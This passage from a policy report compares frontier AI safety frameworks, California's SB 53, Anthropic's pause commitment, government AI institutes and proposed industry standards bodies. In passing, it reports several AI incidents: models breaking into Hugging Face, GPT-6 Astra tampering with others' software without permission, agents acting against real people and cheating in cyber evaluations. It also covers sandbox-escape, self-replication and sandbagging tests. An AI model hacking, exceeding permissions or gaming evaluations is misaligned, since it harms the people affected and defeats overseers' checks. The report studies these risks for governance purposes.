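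The three biological thresholds are similar, and all depend on judgement. It is unclear whether 60% of a laboratory protocol amounts to "significant" or "meaningful" help, so two developers could run the same trial and reach different conclusions. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, which reduces this problem.

OpenAI measures a model's biological help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI of 2023 as the baseline for its separate threshold on novel weapons as destructive as COVID-19. These fixed dates address the Oxford comparison's criticism that developers leave their baselines vague, and they guard against the gradual rise in total risk that the Forum calls "risk creep".

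Anthropic's research threshold is the most quantitative of the six, but it still leaves much to interpretation. In its example, computing power and efficiency each normally increase threefold a year, for 9× total progress. Doubling that pace would mean two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81×. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automated research caused much of the increase and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

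In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace does not meet this test, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. If a chip shortage halved the pace and AI models doubled it again, the threshold would not be crossed unless the models could also replace the whole research staff. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it considers a flat trend weak evidence of that. But if models do most of the work, people could lose track of what the models are doing even at a constant pace. Anthropic covers part of this danger with another threshold, for models that have enough access and skill to sabotage the company's work.

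A model reaches OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control when monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Such a model could presumably hide this ability from the evaluation as well, so a good result would be weak evidence that the model is below that tier. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those on self-improvement.

The frameworks rank higher than ISO/IEC 42001 on the five levels of coverage because they define specific dangers and tie decisions to them. They only partly reach level four because their thresholds are mostly descriptions rather than tests with a pass mark.

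### The December 2025 scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

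| Area | Median | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the largest gap between the median score and the practices that at least one company already follows. It is also where AI companies can most easily apply other industries' experience. A company can appoint a risk officer without a scientific breakthrough, but the median score for having one was 0%.

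Stelling and colleagues call the mitigations for loss-of-control risk "vastly underdeveloped" because companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks.

These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. All six researchers worked at SaferAI when they did the study, and they took their criteria from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. Like the Oxford comparison, the study covers only what companies have put in writing. The finding on loss of control is still informative, but it partly reflects the state of the science, because companies cannot commit in advance to safeguards that do not yet exist. *Open Problems*, discussed earlier, found no consensus on how to steer a model's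 behaviour reliably.

The scores are out of date for the three companies in the table of thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, Google DeepMind updated its framework in April, and OpenAI published a new one in May. Anthropic's score could now be higher or lower. Its new policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, which would probably raise the score, but it specifies fewer safeguards in advance and makes no unconditional promise to pause.

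### Formal standards in the frameworks

Formal standards appear in these documents mainly as background. OpenAI says its approach is "informed by" standards, and names ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. In the same passage it credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, the source of the structure of thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI relies on formal standards more directly for information security, where it aligns its programme with ISO 27001 and three related standards.

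Anthropic has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the certification company Schellman. Anthropic said in its announcement that the certificate built on existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risk. As a demanding security target for its most dangerous models, Anthropic cites a level that the think tank RAND defined for defence against capable state attackers, rather than an ISO standard.

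California has turned this kind of reference into a legal duty. The state's frontier AI law, often known by its bill number, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. They must explain how they:

- incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk
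- choose safeguards and use outside evaluators
- manage risks from using their own models internally

They must also publish a justification if they materially change the framework.

The duty on standards would have a strong effect if a standard contained a limit on biological uplift, because a developer would have to explain publicly how it dealt with that limit. Currently, a developer can name ISO/IEC 42001, under which it sets its own risk criteria, and then present the criteria it had already chosen. The law therefore makes developers' frameworks binding but does not make them more alike. OpenAI's passage on standards, for example, is two sentences long and does not explain how ISO/IEC 42001 affected any tier.

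### How SB 53 is working

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of SB 53 let the state's attorney general change its definitions by regulation, but the final law only has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

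The first major dispute began in a similar way. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any of the four categories of its new framework. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

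It isn't obvious who is right. OpenAI's framework includes a review of the tiers before it accepts a risk, so the company should have assigned them at least internally. But the framework provides for using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which OpenAI could cite in its defence. Stelling and colleagues had criticised such discretionary wording because it makes broken promises hard to prove. The law could even encourage it, since companies can reduce their risk of fines by promising less.

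The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models exposed another gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the break-in, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. One likely reason for the omission is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to amend the law and "expand safeguards".

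The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined the law in *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a group that Scott Singer led and that included Marta Ziosi. They are more positive. In their view, SB 53 should be judged mainly by the evidence it produces. Companies know the most about their models, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims. The group calls this a "critical first step" but finds that California still needs to:

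- strengthen the organisations that evaluate and assess models
- make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research

Carnegie's report is more a guide to implementing the law than an assessment of its first year. It treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Its first two recommendations support ARI's complaint, because a "trust but verify" approach does not work very well without someone able to verify. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the California office that receives incident reports, but both worked on the report before taking those jobs.

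Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. If this trend continues, the quality of the frameworks will matter more.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Critics say that companies set their own limits and loosen them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic is the best test of this criticism, because its promises were among the strictest and it has published every version. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate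 safeguards in place in time.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It still commits to maintain its existing safeguards against biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. Its remaining promises to delay highly capable models apply in two situations:

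- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety. It will then delay until it at least matches their safeguards.

Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival. If four competitors have excellent safeguards and a fifth has poor ones, the second condition fails. Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions are met. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

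Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose, for example, that five developers each add two percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 10%. If one pauses, the total falls to 8% at best, and stays higher if its customers and researchers move to the other four. Each developer can therefore conclude that pausing achieves little and sacrifices a lot. All five continue and the risk stays at 10%, even if each would prefer that all of them stopped.

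Anthropic is right that one company's promise cannot solve this. But the other four companies can make the same argument, and a careful developer's public promise was one of the few things that put pressure on them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, credits Anthropic's original policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complains that Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that it itself finds reasonable.

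Earlier changes give the charge some support. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed safety buffer for its tests and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025 it excluded model theft by any sophisticated insider from the threats its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released the first model it protected to that standard. Anthropic gave technical reasons each time. It argued, for example, that many users with a jailbreak posed a greater biological risk than a few employees who might steal a model. That is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet shortly before Anthropic first applied it.

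Anthropic has also made some of its rules stricter. It added a threshold for automated research in 2024. Version 3.0 of its framework introduced risk reports, due every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. One roadmap goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as effective as the efforts of all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic calls the roadmap's targets "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and it was moderately confident of achieving this one when it chose it.

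SB 53 did not prevent the change. In December 2025 Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. It published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it withdrew its most important voluntary commitment and publicly explained why. Even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish the revised framework and justify the change.

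The charge is therefore largely correct about who controls the limits, but the evidence that Anthropic acted in bad faith is weak. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough, and it suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this voluntarily until governments take over. Both would need criteria that formal standards do not yet contain, which is why a US project aims to write a frontier standard.

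## Guidance from government AI institutes

Anthropic wants outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, and several governments already employ people who could do part of that work. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart inside NIST soon afterwards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The institutes test models and write guidance for developers on managing them.

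### What an institute can do that a committee cannot

A government AI institute can examine a model before its public release. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists joint British and American tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and a study of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 a year later. Members of an SC 42 working group first see a new model at its public release, unless they work for its developer.

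State testers can also use secret information. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have "unique capability and expertise" to bring in information on national security risks. For biological weapons, a tester might know which laboratory step defeated an earlier weapons programme and check whether a model helps with that step. A standards committee could hardly circulate such a test to national bodies around the world. However, outsiders cannot repeat a secret test, so it would fit poorly into a standard whose requirements have to be verifiable.

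Institutes also publish quickly. After AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 28 September it had published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software, without permission, more often than previous OpenAI models. AISI had therefore published a test of an unforeseen behaviour in about two months. By comparison, SC 42's 12-page amendment on generative AI terms is on course to take almost three and a half years.

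A standard at level four would need much of this output. AISI has published a benchmark for whether models can replicate themselves, another for whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and a comparison of ten methods for detecting models that underperform on purpose. These tools measure an ability or a method, but they do not set a limit on how much of a dangerous ability is acceptable.

Two of AISI's findings from July 2026 show why such tests are hard to write into a standard. It found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and agents' measured ability changed when testers let them use more computing power. A standard might, for example, fail any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks on a budget of $100 per task. A model that completes 40% on that budget would pass, even if it completes 60% on a budget of $1,000 per task, which a moderately rich attacker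 could afford. The committee would have to choose a budget and revise it as computing gets cheaper.

### What the institutes lack

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how fragile its access is. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

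A month later, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, and it gives the state no say when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. The EU is the main exception, because its AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under the AI Act.

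The institutes also have no consensus procedure. NIST asks for public comments but decides itself how to respond to them. It doesn't have to show that it tried to resolve sustained objections, and other countries have no vote. This is a large part of why the institutes are fast, but it gives other countries less reason to accept their guidance.

The missing procedure matters more for limits than for methods, because experts in different countries can test a published method by repeating the experiment. How much help with a weapon to tolerate is a political choice, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that a government accountable to Parliament must make such choices. The lack of definitions of acceptable harm comes first on the committee's list of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. An institute that published a limit on biological uplift would be filling that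 gap without having been asked to.

### The US centre

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. AISI still used that name in July 2026, for a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but by October was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The newest name matches President Trump's official renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" at the end of September, as reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

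The centre's mandate dates from the June 2025 reorganisation. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign models, help industry develop voluntary standards, and defend American interests against foreign regulation the department considered burdensome. A new name does not by itself change this mandate. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 30 September 2026), still lists testing and the development of guidelines and standards among its tasks.

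In formal standard-setting, the centre can write drafts and send experts, but ANSI holds the American vote in SC 42. The centre's influence also depends on what the White House wants from standards, which is partly commercial. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* predicts that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, which could take over some of this work.

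### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is the most detailed US government text on dangerous capabilities. "Dual-use" here means useful for both ordinary and harmful purposes. NIST released the first draft in July 2024. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), which the leading developers fund, supported the draft but wanted changes.

| Subject | What the first draft asks of developers | The Forum's comment |
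|---|---|---|
| Threat profiles | Describe who might misuse the model and how, and consider consulting outside experts | Specify the expertise, such as virologists with laboratory experience |
| Impact | Estimate the harm, and how much the model helps compared with other resources | Call this "marginal risk" explicitly |
| Theft | Protect the model with good security practice | Supports this |
| Evaluations | Document the tasks and methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them | Keep some of the material hidden |
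| Disclosure | Share methods and results | Warn about the dangers of publishing too much |

The developer of the hypothetical model from the earlier sections would have to describe a novice who wants to make a pathogen, then measure how much the model helps. ISO/IEC 23894 never directs a developer to do this. But the draft's comparison includes "other machine learning models", so a developer could still choose a rival's model as the baseline and report only a small increase in risk. The Forum's own example compares a model with online search, which would give a larger figure, but explicit marginal-risk language does not require that baseline.

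The Forum's advice on disclosure is sounder. A published test can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. The Forum suggests publishing some of the tasks and withholding the rest. If a model later scores 80% on the published tasks and 45% on equally hard hidden ones, testers have good reason to distrust the 80%. However, outsiders have to rely on the developer for the hidden tasks unless an institute holds them.

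It also asked NIST to distinguish a model from the system built around it. A developer needs to test both, because customers use the system with its filters on, but someone who steals the model can run it without them.

NIST issued a second draft in January 2025 that explicitly adopted the marginal-risk approach and added material on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. This met the Forum's main request, though others may have asked for the same thing. Neither draft quantifies acceptable risk. NIST conceded in the first draft that methods for evaluating safeguards "are nascent" and that isolated tests provide little information about the likelihood or severity of real harm.

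### NIST's draft testing standard

NIST publishes AI 800-1 as guidance under its own name. In its "Zero Drafts" project, by contrast, NIST writes an early version of a standard, collects public comments and then offers the text to a standards body as a starting point for the body's usual consensus process.

In 2025 NIST published an outline for such a draft, covering the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI in general. In the outline, NIST recognised that engineers often cannot prove mathematically that "large AI models" meet a specification (formal verification), and that tests of these models tend to yield probabilities rather than definite answers.

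The Frontier Model Forum (2025) considered this a constructive start but wanted more on the problem that testers cannot list a general-purpose model's abilities in advance. It asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, and asked NIST to contribute the result to SC 42 as an extension of existing ISO/IEC standards.

It also asked NIST to separate testing during development from testing for conformity assessment. The distinction matters for level five because an outside certifier cannot grant or refuse a certificate based on an exploratory test with no clear pass mark, even though a developer can learn a lot from one.

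The Forum's request is partly self-interested. The Forum recommended four of its own technical reports as sources for the appendix, so its members' current practice could become the content of an American draft and then an international one. SC 42's members would be free to rewrite that draft, which makes this less worrying. The request also shows that the group representing the largest Western developers wanted frontier testing in a formal standard, at least in principle.

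### The network's first document and AISI's October statement

The institutes formed an international network in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They have since dropped "safety" from its name and now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the network completed its first best-practice document, a guide to evaluating advanced AI, in July 2026. Members meeting in Seoul that month were still discussing open questions about testing agents. Common methods would be useful even without common limits, because two institutes may disagree about the same model's abilities only because they allowed it different tools or computing budgets.

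Shared software may improve consistency as much as the document does. AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. They suggest that it could become the industry standard. This would be an informal standard, adopted for convenience without a committee vote.

In 2023, before the AI Security Institute (AISI) existed, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* named misuse and loss of control among the main risks and encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) starts from the view that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. AISI is most concerned about risks that now appear while a developer is still building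 a model. Standards based on product safety are poorly suited to covering these risks because they mostly deal with products already on the market.

AISI calls for new technical practices and controls, and wants to develop them with companies and partners such as the US centre. It does not seek to mandate them, but says they "could later inform formal technical standards". This is the clearest public statement by an institute that its guidance is meant as a first stage towards formal standards, though AISI sets no date and names no standards body.

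### The G7 and China

In October 2023, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. The code asks companies to pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last item touches on loss of control and automated AI research, which no formal standard addressed at the time.

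The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the reporting framework for the code. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) analyses 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The questions fall under seven themes, including risk identification, security and incident management, and some now combine tick-boxes with written answers. Readers can therefore count how many organisations report a practice and see how each describes it, but they cannot tell from a ticked box whether the practice works. The OECD also redesigned the form to attract smaller companies, so readers may learn little about frontier developers from a high count.

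China's equivalent is its AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and could escape human control. The second version makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and sets no tests or numerical limits, but TC260 also writes Chinese national standards, so its ideas can enter formal standards more directly than those of AISI or the OECD.

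### Grades

All these texts are voluntary, so none reaches level three, which needs a requirement. The last column shows what a standards committee could take from each.

| Document | Weapons and cyber misuse | Loss of control | Usable material |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 (drafts) | Level 2 | None; covers deliberate misuse by people | A full process for misuse risk |
| NIST testing outline (2025) | No level; general testing | No level; general testing | A structure for a testing standard |
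| Network best practice (2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Evaluation methods |
| UK government guidance (2023) | Level 1 | Level 1 | Early list of practices |
| AISI statement (2026) | Unclear | Level 1, through oversight during development | Priorities for new practices |
| Hiroshima code and OECD reports | Level 1 | Level 1, through self-copying | Public accounts of company practice |
| China's framework | Level 1 | Level 1 | Risk categories and principles |

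AI 800-1 would reach level three for misuse if its recommendations became requirements, and its wording is specific enough to make that change fairly easy. Reaching level four would be harder, because no text in the table gives an agreed limit to test against.

### Three models of cooperation

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed three ways for institutes to work together on standards. It rated each for responsiveness (how well it keeps up with AI progress), legitimacy (how widely countries and interested parties would accept it) and technical expertise.

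| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

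The paper presents these as parallel tracks that the institutes keep consistent. It assigns thresholds to the Seoul group because thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk, and like-minded countries should find it easier to agree on those.

Only the Seoul group has largely come about. All ten members of the network except Kenya signed the declaration, and Germany and Italy take part in the network only through the EU. But the network has produced guidance on evaluation rather than thresholds. It was also less responsive than was hoped in the paper. Its first document came about 20 months after its first meeting in November 2024, whereas the EU's drafters wrote the whole Code of Practice in nine months. Washington's request that developers keep new models from British testers showed that even close allies in the network may not share what they would need to set a threshold together.

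The US and China have no comparable track. China is outside the network, and the White House describes AI as a race. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, still included dialogue with China among his priorities for the White House in October 2026.

SC 42 already had a broad membership, so the third track needed only the institutes' involvement. NIST's Zero Drafts are the most direct attempt so far to provide it. The paper's low rating for SC 42's expertise may also be too harsh, since company engineers can join its working groups. China used this track for its 2024 proposal on generative AI, and SC 42 accepted the project without waiting for the institutes.

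## Standards bodies set up by industry

AI companies send staff to SC 42 and comment on NIST's drafts. In 2026, some also began setting up their own standards bodies. The Appia Foundation, which opened in June, covers AI in general. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for the most capable models only.

### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects, launched Appia on 17 June 2026. Its announcement (Linux Foundation, 2026) lists 13 initial members. Three are large AI developers (OpenAI, Google and Microsoft), and six are industrial or technology companies (Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric, Ericsson and Arm). The others are Mastercard and three smaller firms, Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI. Anthropic and Meta are not on the list. Some members would use the results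 in their own business. For example, Nemko tests and certifies products, and Armilla wants evidence that lets insurers price AI risk.

Appia is meant to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, a company defines its own measures for verifying its AI system. An Appia specification could list the tests that count as evidence for a customer service chatbot. Appia sorts its specifications into a "Requirements and Guidance" layer and an "Assessment Enablement" layer. Judging by the names, the first will cover what a company should do and the second how someone else can check it.

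The specifications are modular, so each company is assessed only on the parts relevant to its role, and it can pass the evidence on to its customers. This would help the small firm described earlier, which builds a hiring tool on a frontier model and knows little about the model itself. Suppose 500 such firms use the same model, and a test of its resistance to hidden instructions costs $20,000. If the developer pays for one test and shares the result, instead of each firm paying for its own, the total saving is almost $10 million. But if the test is badly designed, all 500 firms will be relying on a flawed result.

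The launch announcement names no specification on frontier risk and doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, gave loans, schools and jobs as examples of decisions that need trustworthy AI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives Appia a broader purpose, connecting it to outside evaluations of frontier models. According to OpenAI, reports on these evaluations should disclose the system tested, its tools, the resources available and the methods used to draw out its abilities. A specification requiring those details would be useful, because test results depend heavily on them.

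The specification would still describe how to report tests, without limiting what the model may do. Appia starts from existing standards, and no formal standard sets a limit for biological uplift, so Appia would have to write one itself. Most of its members have no particular expertise in biological weapons.

Appia has a possible route into the formal standards system. Its host within the Linux Foundation, the Joint Development Foundation, has already had specifications on open source software published as ISO/IEC standards.

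### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for the second body comes from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the organisation could coordinate a slowdown in development if tests revealed major risks.

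Hassabis wanted federal oversight of the body, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have more power. He called for a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block a model's release from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Anthropic nevertheless joined Google and OpenAI in the talks, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

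By then federal oversight had become unlikely. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

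Most of what is public about the resulting plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, in September. They described four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- accrediting auditors

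Clarifying developers' existing commitments could be the most valuable work. Their frameworks depend on phrases such as "significant" or "meaningful" help with a weapon, and a shared body could agree on one interpretation and a matching test.

Much else was undecided, including who could join. The organisers expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, but to include them if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to the US government's centre, CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources.

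The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. It appears not to have opened by early December 2026. Government backing is possible, since the Director of National Intelligence was reportedly considering an industry-led organisation of this kind in October.

### What FINRA has that a copy would lack

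FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could easily copy those features, but they are not the source of FINRA's power.

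A 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act lets private associations register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate their members. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join one such association, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can discipline FINRA itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision.

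| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary |
| Approval of rules | SEC approves most of them | No outside approval |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the right to deal with the public | Probably loss of membership |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Undecided |

Without a statute, the Standards Authority could enforce only what its members had agreed to in a contract. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model from the earlier sections joins, and the authority asks it to delay the release for 30 days while testers examine the biological risk. If the release would bring in $20 million a day, the delay would cost $600 million. The developer could resign and release the model anyway unless the contract made leaving more expensive than that, and few companies would sign such a contract.

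Existing Californian law could add some pressure to follow the authority's rules. A large developer that wrote them into its published framework would break the law by ignoring them, though it could avoid a fine by revising the framework first. Large customers and insurers might have more influence if they refused to deal with non-members.

### OpenAI's proposal for linked standards

OpenAI is involved in both bodies and has proposed an international system. On 9 September its head of global affairs promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wrote that these standards would complement mandatory federal rules but could not replace them.

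Twelve days later OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asks the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting, building on the AI institutes that other governments have founded. Each government would then decide whether to put the standards into its own law. OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses" or a mandatory review before release.

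The proposal lists three subjects:

- Measurement: how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company, and how far that brings the company towards AI that develops its own successors.
- Human oversight: which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
- Incidents: how to classify, track and report them, with common levels of severity.

The first two would fill a gap, since none of the formal texts graded earlier addresses automated AI research. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the third would apply to incidents during testing as well as after release. That would cover cases like the July break-in at Hugging Face.

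A company using a measurement standard could report, for example, that AI agents did 70% of its research work last month, and an oversight standard could require someone to review certain experiments. Neither standard would determine whether 70% is too much. Lehane had called for shared "safety bars" for slowing or stopping development. OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This goes further than the September proposal, but competitors would have to agree on a limit or a government would have to impose one.

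OpenAI takes part in SC 42, but under its plan the work would be coordinated by CAISI, an American agency in which other countries have no vote. OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, but a government that distrusts the US government may doubt that they would be neutral under this arrangement. The Standards Authority could become the American industry body in such a system, though neither OpenAI's proposal nor the reports about the authority establish a link between the two.

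### Control by the largest developers

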